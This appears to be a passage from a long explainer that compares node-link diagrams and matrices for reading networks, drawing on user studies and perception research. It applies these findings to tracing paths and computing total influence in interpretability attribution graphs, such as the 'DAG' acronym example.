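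On task 10, matrix users were significantly faster than diagram users on the ingredients network, but less accurate. Okoe and colleagues looked at the individual answers and found that many matrix users had given up. According to an earlier draft, *Revisited Network Representations*, they did so after the first or second of the five trials. One participant commented that they had no idea how to find the number of links and had guessed. On the airport network, diagram users were both faster and more accurate. Okoe and colleagues suspect that giving up may also explain why matrix users were quicker on task 5.

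A short time is therefore evidence of an easy task only if the answers are right. Even the accuracy scores probably overstate how well the matrix worked for task 10, because the scoring formula gives partial credit for a plausible guess.

### Clusters and memory

Matrices did well on the tasks about clusters, but these tasks were easier than their names suggest because the colours already showed the clusters. Counting clusters (task 6) meant counting coloured areas, and people did it only once. Deciding whether two nodes were in the same cluster (task 8) meant comparing two colours. Nobody had to find a cluster in an uncoloured drawing, which is what the connectivity category is about.

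Task 3 is more informative. In a matrix, a cluster forms a square block, and the fuller the block, the more connections the cluster has inside it. In a diagram, the reader has to judge a patch of overlapping lines. Okoe and colleagues expected the matrix to have a similar advantage in task 7, because readers can compare the sizes of two groups by comparing two lengths along the matrix's border. They didn't find one, and on one trial diagram users scored 0.92 and matrix users 0.75. They guess that some matrix users looked at the number of filled cells, which shows how many edges a group has, not how many nodes.

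A few minutes after task 9, diagram users were better at remembering the answers they had given. This result deserves some caution, because they had also done better on task 9 itself, and a person may forget a guess sooner than an answer they worked out. On the other memory task, recognising nodes from earlier, neither drawing had a clear advantage.

### An older experiment that favoured matrices

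The experiment that set the terms of this debate was by Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (2004), with a fuller analysis in a 2005 article. They used random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes at densities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, where a higher density means that edges join more of the possible pairs. Fekete (2014), in *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs*, lists the seven tasks:

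- estimating the number of nodes;
- estimating the number of edges;
- finding the node with the most connections;
- finding a node by name;
- finding an edge between two nodes;
- finding a common neighbour;
- finding a path.

Node-link diagrams were preferable for small, sparse graphs. Matrices did better on graphs with more than 20 nodes and on dense graphs, except for finding a path.

Later papers disagree about that exception. Okoe and colleagues write in both of their papers that matrices did better on all tasks when the graphs were large and dense. *Evaluating Multivariate Network Visualization Techniques* says instead that diagrams were better for paths at every size and density. This matches the 2004 paper by Ghoniem and colleagues, who wrote that path finding was "consistently in favor of node-link diagrams". Fekete's 2014 summary of the 2005 article makes the same exception.

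The results of the two experiments agree for common neighbours and paths, but not for finding a single edge or judging which node has the most connections. For those two tasks, Ghoniem and colleagues found matrices better above 20 nodes, while Okoe and colleagues found diagrams better. The size and sparsity of the graphs could explain this. Okoe's network was larger, so its matrix needed more zooming. It was also sparser, which helps diagrams because extra edges make a diagram harder to read but only fill more cells in a matrix.

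### Six hundred people and two small social networks

Ren, Marusich and colleagues tested small networks in *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks* (2019). They showed each of 600 people recruited online a network of either 20 people with 19 edges or 50 people with 71 edges. Both networks came from simulated intelligence reports, with invented names, made for military exercises and research. A third of the participants used a node-link diagram, and the rest used a matrix sorted either by the people's home towns or by their number of connections.

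Each participant received 17 questions, drawn from five of Lee and colleagues' categories, in random order. There was no time limit, and participants who were stuck could press a button marked "Cannot Answer". This is a better design than a countdown because it lets people skip a question without inventing an answer.

Overall, people using the node-link diagram took about a fifth less time than those using either matrix and were more accurate. Their advantage grew with the number of edges they had to search across to answer a question, and it was smaller in the 50-person network than in the 20-person one. Matrices did better only where their sorting helped. In the larger network, people found the best-connected person faster and more accurately when the matrix was sorted by number of connections, and they counted a town's inhabitants faster when it was sorted by town.

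If anything, these figures overstate how well people perform with a matrix. Of the people who began the training with a diagram, 94% finished the experiment, compared with 78% of those who began with a matrix. Ren and colleagues point out that the matrix users who stayed may have been more persistent or more able than the average diagram user.

On common neighbours, Ren and colleagues found the opposite of Okoe and colleagues. Node-link diagrams outperformed matrices, and this was one of the two categories where their lead was largest. *On Time and Space* (Filipov, Arleo and colleagues, 2022) describes the two studies' findings as not significantly different, which is fair overall but not for this task.

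| Question | Ghoniem and colleagues (over 20 nodes) | Okoe and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two nodes connected? | matrix | node-link | no advantage for matrix |
| Which node has the most connections? | matrix | node-link (choice of two) | matrix, if sorted for it (50 nodes) |
| Which neighbours do these nodes share? | matrix | matrix | node-link |
| What is the path between these nodes? | node-link | node-link | node-link |

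Ren and colleagues attribute the differences between their results and Ghoniem's to the type of graph. In social networks, a few people have many connections and most have few. Node-link diagrams may suit this uneven spread better than the even spread of a random graph. But this can't explain why their results differ from those of Okoe and colleagues, whose networks had the same kind of uneven spread.

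A likelier reason is that Ren's networks had so few edges. In the larger one, the average person had fewer than three connections, so a reader can take in two people's connections at a glance and a matrix has little clutter to remove. The way the question marked the nodes may also have mattered. In Okoe's task 4, both nodes were highlighted from the start, so a matrix user could go straight to comparing the two rows. In Ren's experiment, people highlighted a node by pointing at its name in the question, which works for only one name at a time. Neither study tested these explanations.

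Ren's results also weaken the rule that matrices are better above 20 nodes. Diagrams did better on most questions about Ren's 50-person network, while matrices did better on most questions about Ghoniem's 50-node random graphs. The best choice of drawing therefore depends on the density and the task as well as the number of nodes. Following a path was the only task for which the same type of drawing did better in all three experiments.

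### Other choices that affect the comparison

"Node-link diagram" and "matrix" each cover many possible drawings. Sansen, Bourqui and colleagues warn that the choice of layout for a diagram or ordering for a matrix may influence the result. Ghoniem ordered matrices alphabetically, while Okoe ordered them to show clusters. Ren used two orders, whose times differed by about a fifth on some kinds of question, and each was faster on the questions it suited. People who used the order based on connections also remembered the network as smaller than diagram users did, perhaps because most of the filled cells were crowded into one corner.

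Readers can also be faster with one drawing and more accurate with the other. Filipov and colleagues tested 68 students on networks of about 40 nodes that changed over time. When the students had to find when something first appeared, they took 73 seconds on average with diagrams and 98 with matrices, but were right 75% of the time with diagrams and 81% with matrices. The better drawing for such a task depends on how serious a mistake would be.

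Henry and Fekete's *MatLink* (2007) combines the two by drawing curved links along the borders of a matrix and showing how nodes are connected as the pointer moves. In their experiment, it did significantly better than the conventional drawings on most tasks, especially those about paths. A matrix's weakness with paths therefore depends partly on what the software adds to it.

### What changes with direction, weight and density

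None of the three main experiments used a graph much like an attribution graph. Okoe's and Ren's networks were undirected, and Abdelaal's *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based* found that 68% of the networks in evaluation studies were too. In an undirected matrix each edge appears twice, so a node's row and column contain the same information, but in an attribution graph they differ. With the layout used in this reference, a reader compares two features' columns to find what both feed and their rows to find what feeds both, so anyone who mixes them up will answer the wrong question. However, because the graph is acyclic, sorting the nodes from input to output puts every filled cell on one side of the diagonal. This would give a matrix reader some sense of direction, which the matrices in these experiments lacked.

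The edges in all three experiments also had no weights. A reader of an attribution graph usually wants to know which shared neighbour receives a lot from both features, and in a matrix would have to compare shades or numbers along the two columns. There is some evidence that matrices work well for weighted graphs. Okoe and colleagues cite work by Alper and colleagues in which people compared weighted graphs more successfully with matrices than with diagrams, but comparing two whole graphs is a different task from reading one.

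Density may matter most. The ingredients network has about four edges per node and Ren's networks have one or so, while the pruned graphs of the image-generating model in the first section had roughly 50 or more. Ghoniem's random graphs are the closest to those in density, and matrices did best on them. A matrix is therefore worth trying for questions about direct inputs and shared neighbours in an attribution graph, even though Anthropic's interface and most published figures use node-link diagrams. Diagrams beat matrices for tracing routes in Ghoniem's experiment, but his largest graphs had 100 nodes, and a route from a token to an output may still be hard to follow in a crowded diagram.

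The readers were different as well. In Okoe's second study, people rated their experience with network drawings at 2 out of 5 on average. Practice might change the results. In Ren's experiment, matrix users started slower but were about as fast as diagram users by the last of the 17 questions. Their accuracy didn't improve, but an hour is a short time to learn an unfamiliar drawing. Ren and colleagues mention one experiment with professionals, by Berardi, Solovey and Cummings (2013), in which US Air Force intelligence analysts looked for leaders and clusters in a network of 34 people. The analysts were faster and more accurate with the node-link diagram, but the novices were too on a network that small.

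## Which perceptual processes each task uses

Experiments like those of Okoe and colleagues measure how quickly and accurately people answer, but not how they reach their answers. Okoe and colleagues could only guess why matrix users did badly at finding a single edge. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict whether a result will hold for another network or layout. In *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science*, Bae, Cave and colleagues (2025) look for explanations in research on human vision. They describe five perceptual processes and match them to common graph tasks, separately for node-link diagrams and matrices.

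The work began in early 2023 at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany. The seminar's report, *Perception in Network Visualization* by Klein, Kobourov and colleagues (2023), describes a working group of four people who wanted to expand Lee and colleagues' taxonomy and then run experiments on how tasks, perception and design are related. The 2025 paper contains the expanded taxonomy and proposals for experiments, but no new data. Four of its authors collected 27 phenomena from vision research, which the team sorted into six classes and then reworked into five processes. The match between tasks and processes is therefore expert judgement based on earlier studies.

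### The five processes

Attention limits detailed processing to part of what the eyes take in. People can spread their attention over a whole drawing or narrow it to one node. Following an edge through several crossings requires keeping attention on that line. Studies of curve tracing cited by Bae and colleagues found that people trace at an average of about 40 degrees of visual angle per second, which is most of the width of a desktop monitor. Those studies didn't use graphs, where crossings give a reader more chances to end up on the wrong line.

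In visual search, the reader moves their attention from item to item until they find the target. A single red node among black ones seems to pop out, however many black ones there are. If all the nodes look alike, the reader has to check their labels one by one, and most node-link diagrams and matrices require this slower kind of search. Finding a name among 50 nodes would take about 25 checks on average, but only five or six if the reader knew it was on one of ten red nodes.

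Perceptual organization joins separate marks into larger units. People tend to group marks that are close together, look alike, lie along a smooth curve or are connected by a line. A reader sees at once that a graph has two components if the layout leaves a gap between them.

Ensemble coding is a rapid estimate of some property of a whole set, such as its average size, colour or density. It lets a reader see that one region of a diagram has more edges than another without counting them, but it doesn't show which nodes a particular edge joins. People can tell at a glance that a node has three edges, but with larger numbers they have to count or accept the rough estimate that ensemble coding gives.

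Object recognition matches a shape to one in long-term memory. An experienced reader may recognise three mutually linked nodes as a triangle, much as a chess master recognises a familiar arrangement of pieces.

The boundaries between these processes aren't sharp. Bae and colleagues use the white space between two components as an example of object recognition, but they attribute counting components to perceptual organization. An experiment that shows only that people spot components easily can't distinguish between the two processes.

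### Matching processes to tasks

Bae and colleagues base their table on Lee and colleagues' taxonomy but group some tasks differently. They list shortest paths, clusters, connected components and bridges under "common connection", whereas Lee and colleagues put all four under connectivity. They also call finding a shortest path a common-connection task in the text, so the grouping in the table isn't a slip. Articulation points, another connectivity task, have their own group, called "end points". Lee and colleagues used "common connection" to mean finding the neighbours that several nodes share, and the table has no row for that task.

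The table below keeps Lee and colleagues' categories and lists the main processes that Bae and colleagues discuss for each task in a node-link diagram.

| Task | Category in the 2006 taxonomy | Group in the 2025 table | Main processes discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a node's neighbours | adjacency | direct connection | visual search for the node, attention to its edges, ensemble coding to estimate a large number of them |
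| Find everything reachable from a node | accessibility | accessibility | no worked example |
| Find the neighbours two nodes share | common connection | none | none |
| Find the shortest path between two nodes | connectivity | common connection | visual search for both ends, attention along the edges |
| Find clusters | connectivity | common connection | perceptual organization, ensemble coding, object recognition |
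| Find a bridge | connectivity | common connection | attention, ensemble coding to notice a thin link between dense regions |

An accessibility task consists of repeated adjacency searches, so it should need the same processes several times. It also needs memory, because the reader must track which nodes they have already counted. Memory isn't one of the five processes, although "internal representation" was among the six earlier classes.

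The lack of a row for shared neighbours matters more, because Okoe et al. and Ren et al. disagree about which drawing suits this task. The framework could have helped explain the disagreement, although one likely advantage of the matrix again involves memory, since its readers have less to remember.

The table supports the earlier argument that the connectivity category groups unlike tasks, because finding a path and finding clusters rely on largely different processes. Changing the layout could easily help with one and not the other.

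### Fewer crossings, slower answers

Designers of layout algorithms usually try to reduce edge crossings. Bae and colleagues' most striking example is an experiment in which the drawing with the fewest crossings did badly. Dwyer, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparison of User-Generated and Automatic Graph Layouts*, tested 12 layouts of one 50-person social network. Participants in an earlier study had made nine of the layouts, and software had generated the other three. The 188 people in the final analysis each chose two layouts and did four tasks with both. One task was to select a clique of six, meaning six people who all know each other.

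In the orthogonal layout, edges run horizontally and vertically with right-angled bends. The force-directed layout draws edges as straight lines and places nodes by treating edges as springs that pull linked nodes together while all nodes repel each other. The orthogonal drawing had 7 crossings and the force-directed drawing had 13. But 97% of people found the clique in the force-directed drawing, compared with 80% in the orthogonal one. Correct answers took an average of 8.1 seconds with the force-directed drawing and 26.9 seconds with the orthogonal one.

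Bae and colleagues attribute this to object recognition. The force-directed layout pulls a clique into a dense clump of crossing lines, which readers have learned to recognise, so the clutter may even help.

The data are too limited to support this explanation. Only ten people used the orthogonal layout, which they had chosen themselves, so 80% means eight people. Dwyer and colleagues left the layout out of their significance tests and call the sample too small to be conclusive. They also point out that the edges inside the clique had many bends. If the bends made those edges hard to follow, the problem was attention rather than recognition.

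The circular layout in the same experiment is better evidence that a layout can suit one task and fail at another. Only one of the 27 people who used it found the clique, a significantly worse result than with any other layout in the tests. Yet 93% found the articulation point, in under three seconds on average. The layout put the clique's members almost in a row along one side of the circle, with the edges between them at very narrow angles. This would make the clique hard to recognise as a unit and its edges hard to tell apart, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

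### Three layouts and five tasks

*Comparing the Readability of Graph Layouts using Eyetracking and Task-oriented Analysis* (Pohl, Schmitt and Diehl, 2009) also found that cliques are hard to find in orthogonal drawings. The study tracked the eye movements of 36 students as they did five tasks on nine drawings. The graphs were random, with 10, 15 or 20 nodes and an average of three edges per node. Each graph appeared in a force-directed layout, an orthogonal layout and a hierarchical layout, which arranges the nodes in layers.

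| Task | Force-directed | Orthogonal | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a named node is present | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| Find a path between two nodes | 93% | 91% | 58% |
| Find a pattern shown in a picture | over 81%, 14 s | 53%, 22 s | 58%, 22 s |
| Find a clique of four from a description | 76%, 10 s | 31%, 23 s | 29%, 19 s |
| Find the node with the most edges | 75–78%, about 15 s | 78%, about 15 s | 75%, about 15 s |

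The force-directed layout had a statistically significant overall advantage for finding the pattern and the clique, and its advantage for cliques was significant at every graph size. Layout made no significant difference in finding the node with the most edges.

Judging from the eye-tracking data, the students searched for a clique by looking at groups of nodes that were close together and then inspecting the connections within each group. They had the fewest groups to check in the force-directed drawings. In terms of the five processes, this search looks like perceptual organization followed by attention to individual edges. The students searched in the same way when they had a picture of the pattern, apparently without trying to find a matching shape. That counts against object recognition as the main reason force-directed layouts make cliques easier to find, at least for people without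 much practice. Dwyer and colleagues' participants probably had little practice either, since the experiment began by teaching them what a clique is.

The students had trouble finding paths in the hierarchical layout and often looked at places where edges crossed. In the orthogonal layout, nearly everyone found a path, but it was the shortest one only 2% of the time, compared with 68% in the force-directed layout. The longer paths weren't mistakes, since Pohl and colleagues hadn't asked for the shortest one, but they show how differently people moved through the same graph. The students seem to have ignored long edges in the orthogonal drawings, even where one would have been a shortcut.

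When looking for the node with the most edges, the students concentrated on three or four candidates and counted edges only on those. This fits a strategy of estimating quickly by ensemble coding, then counting carefully. Bae and colleagues suggest that future eye-tracking experiments might reveal this strategy. But the gaze maps for this task combine all the students and the whole viewing time, so they don't show which step came first.

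Force-directed layouts aren't always best for finding dense groups. In an experiment by Al-Naami and colleagues that Bae and colleagues reanalyse, people counted loose or hard-to-separate clusters faster and more accurately when the nodes lay in order along a curve. Bae and colleagues suggest that the ordering concentrates each cluster's edges into a distinct dense patch, which people detect quickly through ensemble coding. Al-Naami and colleagues call for more work on why these layouts help.

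### Counting components

Another reanalysis concerns the difference between node-link diagrams and matrices. In *Graph Thumbnails*, Yoghourdjian, Dwyer and colleagues (2018) gave 26 people up to ten seconds to count the connected components of a 20-node graph. People were faster with node-link diagrams than with matrices and moved their eyes less. They were also more accurate, although accuracy didn't differ significantly between diagrams and coloured matrices.

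According to Bae and colleagues, the diagrams let people group the nodes by the white space between components, and the matrices had no such space. They conclude that people group marks by position more readily than by colour.

The experiment wasn't a fair test of colour, however. The colours in Yoghourdjian and colleagues' drawings showed how tightly connected each part of the graph was, not which component it belonged to, so two separate components could have the same colour. Colour might have worked as well as space if each component had its own.

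Practice may also explain part of the difference. Participants needed extra training for the matrices, where they had to learn that two blocks belong to the same component if they overlap by at least one cell. Applying a new rule within ten seconds is harder than noticing a gap. Inserting blank strips between the components in a matrix would be a simple test of the white-space explanation. If missing space is the problem, most of the matrix's disadvantage should disappear.

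The same 26 people also judged which of two graphs had more edges, a task Bae and colleagues don't discuss. Yoghourdjian and colleagues expected matrices to be better because the share of filled cells directly shows the number of edges. Ensemble coding suggests the same prediction, since people are supposed to be good at judging density. But accuracy didn't differ between the drawings, and people were slower with matrices than with plain grey diagrams. In Okoe and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, matrices were better for judging which cluster had more connections inside it. So knowing that a task involves ensemble coding isn't enough to predict which drawing will suit it.

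### Predictions that could fail

Researchers can easily find a process that fits a result after the experiment is over, especially because the table marks only whether a process plays a part in a task, not how much. Bae and colleagues therefore recommend a follow-up experiment. Once researchers have picked a process that might explain why one design works better, they should make that process easier or harder to use and see whether performance changes.

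Bae and colleagues apply this to a study of edge styles by Holten and colleagues, in which people judged whether two highlighted nodes were connected. People were faster and more accurate with tapered or animated edges than with curved ones. Bae and colleagues suspect that tapering and animation make it easier to keep attention on an edge. They propose testing this on paths of different lengths by counting gaze shifts and asking people how much effort the task took. If people shifted their gaze as often with tapered edges as with curved ones, that would count against the explanation.

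An experiment on cliques could show people the same graph in four versions, with the clique's nodes either close together or spread out and its edges either straight or bent. If people find cliques by seeing a compact group, spreading out the nodes should hurt their performance far more than bending the edges. The reverse result would support Dwyer and colleagues' suspicion about bends.

The mapping also implies that the same change to a drawing can affect two tasks differently. Highlighting the two end nodes of a path removes the need for visual search, so it should speed up finding the shortest path but not help with counting clusters. Widening the gaps between clusters should make them easier to count but do little for path finding, and might slow it by making some edges longer. If each change helped both tasks equally, there would be little reason to assign them different processes.

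Other measurements can supplement time and accuracy, though none directly identifies a process. Eye tracking shows where people look, but Bae and colleagues warn that it misses memory and ensemble coding. *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (2020) added physiological measurements to a study of node-link diagrams and found differences in brain activity between easy and hard tasks. Such differences show that one task is more demanding than another, but not why.

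### Larger, directed and weighted graphs

Bae and colleagues limit their framework to static drawings of undirected, unweighted graphs with 21 to 50 nodes and at most two edges per node. Some of the evidence falls outside this range, because the graphs in the component-counting experiment had only 20 nodes. They consider the match between tasks and processes too uncertain to state for networks of around a thousand nodes, and they expect interaction to change it. Attribution graphs are directed and weighted, they usually have far more edges per node, and people read them interactively.

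Some of the five processes would matter less in an interactive attribution graph. A search box can replace most of the visual search for a known feature, and highlighting a node's edges makes them easier to follow. Ensemble coding could cause errors. Bae and colleagues warn that in a dense region readers may see the edges as a texture and assume connections that aren't there. With dozens of edges per node, two groups of features could look strongly linked when most of the lines between them lead to other nodes.

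Perceptual organization could also mislead readers. Dwyer and colleagues note that people see nodes that are close together as a group, whether or not edges join them. In a force-directed layout, closeness usually reflects connections. In the usual layout of an attribution graph, each node's position depends on its token and layer, so closeness mostly reflects where features are active, and two neighbouring features may have nothing else in common.

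The usual layout is also closer to the hierarchical one, which was worst for finding paths in Pohl and colleagues' experiment. But their random graphs had no natural order from top to bottom, while an attribution graph runs from input to output. Pohl and colleagues expected a hierarchical layout to work better for following flows through a graph with a clear hierarchy, but they didn't test this.

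## The acronym graph: which input tokens reach an output

Much of reading an attribution graph is following the flow from input to output. In the first worked example in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model had to construct the acronym. Because the model handles capitals with a separate Caps Lock token, the output node is for the token "dag".

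A reader of this graph will want to know which words of the prompt led to "dag". In the 2006 taxonomy this is an accessibility task, traced backwards from the output. The taxonomy's version has a yes-or-no answer for each node, but in a graph this dense the answer is almost always yes, so it is more useful to ask how much each word contributes.

### Following the letters back to the words

The reader first clicks the output node, and the interface lists the nodes that contribute most to it. The version in the open library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) also lists the nodes that receive the most from the clicked node. So the software finds the node's neighbours (the adjacency task) and sorts them by weight.

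The output "dag" receives direct input from an output feature that Ameisen and colleagues label "say DAG". It also receives direct input from features that promote letters in particular positions, labeled "say D_", "say _A" and "say DA_", where the underscore stands for any letter. Other direct inputs are features for being inside an acronym and for an N at the start of one.

Next, the reader clicks on "say DAG" and works backwards. The path through "say DA_" and "say _A" leads to features that respond to the word "Analytics", and then to the token itself. To find where the D comes from, the reader returns to "say DA_" and follows another branch to "Digital". A third path leads back to "Group". In the full graph, each of these steps may take several clicks, because the published diagram puts similar features in one box. For example, three features respond to "Digital", and six promote a D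 as the first letter.

Ameisen and colleagues say they designed the interface for tracing paths, revisiting nodes and paths, and looking up information about features as needed. The first two aims match the two browsing tasks in the 2006 taxonomy, follow path and revisit. The third is closer to retrieving a value. *Circuit-tracer* also supports revisiting by letting the reader pin nodes, which stay visible in a separate pane with the edges between them. This could help readers who start again from one end when a path leads nowhere, a habit Dawson and colleagues observed.

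The direct inputs of "dag" also include the features for all three words. These edges represent information that attention heads carry to the last position without going through another feature. An adjacency search from the output therefore finds "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" in its first round, before the reader has seen any letter features. But a direct edge isn't necessarily the main route. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the "Analytics" features contribute mostly through the "say" features, which are in layer 13 and later.

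Ameisen and colleagues' interventions can separate direct effects from those that pass through the "say" features. Each intervention changes a feature's activity and holds the outputs of all MLPs up to a chosen layer at values computed in advance. The "say" features can respond and pass the change on only if the chosen layer comes before them. Otherwise, the output receives only the direct effect. The researchers therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" on "dag" to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the chosen layer approached the last one.

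In another experiment, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group's activity in turn. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the letter features that depend on it, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected "say DA_". They point out that such an experiment will almost certainly confirm a single edge, because the edge already measures a linear effect and the attention patterns stay fixed. The real test is whether the change reaches nodes further along the path. These interventions are therefore better evidence about accessibility than about adjacency.

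A node on a path may have little effect by itself. Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" at the original strength had only a minor effect on the output. This is partly because "say _A" contains a single feature and acts on the output through "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" at five times the strength did have an effect.

### Calculating total influence

Nearly any node in an unpruned attribution graph can affect nearly any later one, so a breadth-first search backwards from "dag" would soon reach every token in the prompt. Pruning makes the answer look more selective, but which tokens remain depends partly on the pruning threshold.

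Ameisen and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a number, the total influence of one node on another. They begin with the matrix of edge weights, which has a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. They take absolute values and rescale each row to add up to 1, as in the invented graph. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

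where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of A is the strength of a path with one edge. To get the strength of a longer path, they multiply the shares along it. An entry of A² adds up all two-edge paths between a pair of nodes, an entry of A³ adds up all three-edge paths, and so on. In an acyclic graph the series stops at the longest path, and the inverse gives the same sum without adding the terms one by one.

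An output node's row of B contains the influence of every other node on that output. If the graph explains several candidate tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. Taken literally, the pseudocode in their appendix uses the output nodes' columns instead, which contain only zeros because outputs have no outgoing edges, so the order of multiplication is worth checking before copying it.

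The invented graph from the first section is small enough to work through by hand. Its output y receives 0.7 of its input from r, 0.2 from p and 0.1 from token b. The table shows how the three tokens reach y.

| Token | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Total influence on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.200 (through p) | 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.420 (through p and r) | 0.620 |
| b | 0.100 | none | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.224 (through q and r) | 0.324 |
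| c | none | none | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056 (through q and r) | 0.056 |

An adjacency search from y finds only one token, b, but a has almost twice as much influence on y, all of it indirect. For the feature r, the same calculation gives 0.60 for a, 0.32 for b and 0.08 for c. All three tokens reach both nodes, so a plain accessibility search can't show that a matters most and c hardly matters.

The 2006 taxonomy also covers accessibility within a set number of edges. The weighted equivalent is to stop the series after that many terms. In the invented graph, paths of one edge carry 10% of the tokens' influence on y, paths of up to two edges carry 30%, and paths of up to three carry all of it. Weighting each length by its share of the influence gives an average path length of 2.6. Ameisen and colleagues use this breakdown of influence by path length to compare kinds of transcoder.

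The tokens' shares add up to 1 only because the invented graph has no error nodes. In a real graph, some of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call the share that starts at tokens the replacement score. For the text "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continued with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, so nearly two thirds of the influence in the per-layer graph started at error nodes.

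Some evidence suggests that total influence measures what a reader cares about. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's total influence on the output predicted this change better than the weight of its direct edge did, and much better than how active it was. An accessibility calculation is a better guide than an adjacency list for finding the features that matter to an output. The rank correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier, for the influence of one feature on another, comes from a similar test. Both tests measure only the size of an effect, not whether a feature promotes or suppresses the output.

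### When two routes cancel

The absolute values can make a token look important when its net effect is zero. Suppose a token d provides the whole input of two features. One promotes an output with a weight of +0.3, and the other suppresses it with a weight of −0.3. The output's remaining input, 0.4, comes from elsewhere. The two routes from d cancel, but its total influence is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as a second option. This removes the suppressing route, and the other two inputs, 0.3 and 0.4, become shares of about 0.43 and 0.57. The influence of d is then 0.43, which still isn't zero.

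The figure of 0.6 is arguably right for pruning, because a reader would want to see that two strong routes oppose each other, and dropping d would hide this. But 0.6 does not measure how much d contributed to the output.

A gradient gives an answer that keeps the signs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, compute what they call an input attribution for each unit in the graph. It is a list with one number per input token:

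attribution of token i = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i),

where x(i) is the token's embedding and m is the activation of the unit. The gradient ∂m/∂x(i) measures how fast the unit's activation would change with the embedding. Since it automatically sums over all routes, positive and negative ones can cancel, and token d would get a zero. If every feature in the invented graph simply adds up its inputs, the list for y is (0.620, 0.324, 0.056), the same as before, because that graph has no negative edges.

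A signed sum of zero is also ambiguous, because the token may have no route to the output or may have two strong routes that cancel. A reader who also has the total influence can tell these cases apart, since it would be large only in the second.

Arora and colleagues' graphs use the model's own MLP neurons in place of transcoder features. They compute gradients on a simplified version of the model that treats nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. They use the lists mainly to group and describe neurons, but readers can also use them to answer the accessibility question for any node. A reader could see how much each word contributes to "say DA_" without clicking backwards through the graph, but not which route the contribution takes.

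They also used input attributions to measure how far back in the text neurons depend on. They picked 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and searched 1,000 web documents, cut to 128 tokens each, for the 20 places where each neuron was most active. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the neurons' activation only in the first three layers, and for less and less of it in later layers.

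This is a problem because researchers usually label features by looking at the text around the places where the features are most active. If a feature depends on something 50 tokens earlier, the label may miss it. The problem can't show up in the acronym prompt, which has only about eight tokens. The finding covers only neurons at their most active, though, and transcoder features may behave differently.

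Arora and colleagues found a similar spread when they looked forwards from a neuron. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction. A reader who inspected only the last position would miss these neurons.

### What a missing path proves

"National" is the only word in the group's name with very little influence on "dag". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, an effect that attribution graphs leave out.

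An attention head works in two stages. First, it compares a query computed at the current position with a key computed at each position it can attend to. Each comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. Then the head copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An attribution graph treats the attention pattern as fixed and shows only the copying. If "National" helped a head attend to "Digital", perhaps because the N in the brackets matches its first letter, the graph would show an edge from "Digital" but none from "National".

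The interventions on the acronym graph couldn't test this idea because they also held the attention patterns fixed. A fairer test would replace "National" with another word and run the original model with its attention free to change. If "DAG" became less likely, the word must matter, and comparing the attention patterns with those from the unchanged prompt would show whether it works by directing attention.

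The hypothesis about "National" is plausible because the same gap is obvious in other graphs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short text that mentions an Aunt Sally and ends on a second "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". In the graph, features on the first "Sally" feed the output directly. This correctly shows which token reaches the output but explains almost nothing. The model attended to "Sally" because the word followed an earlier "Aunt", and the graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

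Pruning can also remove paths. In the invented graph, the nodes in order of influence on y are r (0.70), p and a (0.62 each), b (0.324), q (0.28) and c (0.056). With a threshold of 80%, pruning keeps nodes in this order as long as their running total stays within 80% of the sum. That leaves r, p and a, which make up 75%, because adding b would bring the total to 87%. A reader of the pruned graph would conclude that a is the only token y depends on, although b and c together have 38% of the tokens' influence.

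Error nodes can also break a path. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Finally, a token can affect an output by keeping a feature inactive, but the graphs show only active features by default. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. If the model then makes up an answer, an important part of the explanation is a feature with no node in the graph. They found such features by comparing prompts about a known person with prompts about an invented one.

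A missing path in a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that a token doesn't matter. It shows only that the token had no strong effect through active features with attention patterns held fixed.

### Adding attention to the graph

Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) proposed a fix in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position (the query side) and one at the position it attends to (the key side). These contributions add up to the score, apart from some bias and error terms. If 100 features are active at each of the two positions, a single head's score has 10,000 pairs, so the reader sees them sorted by size.

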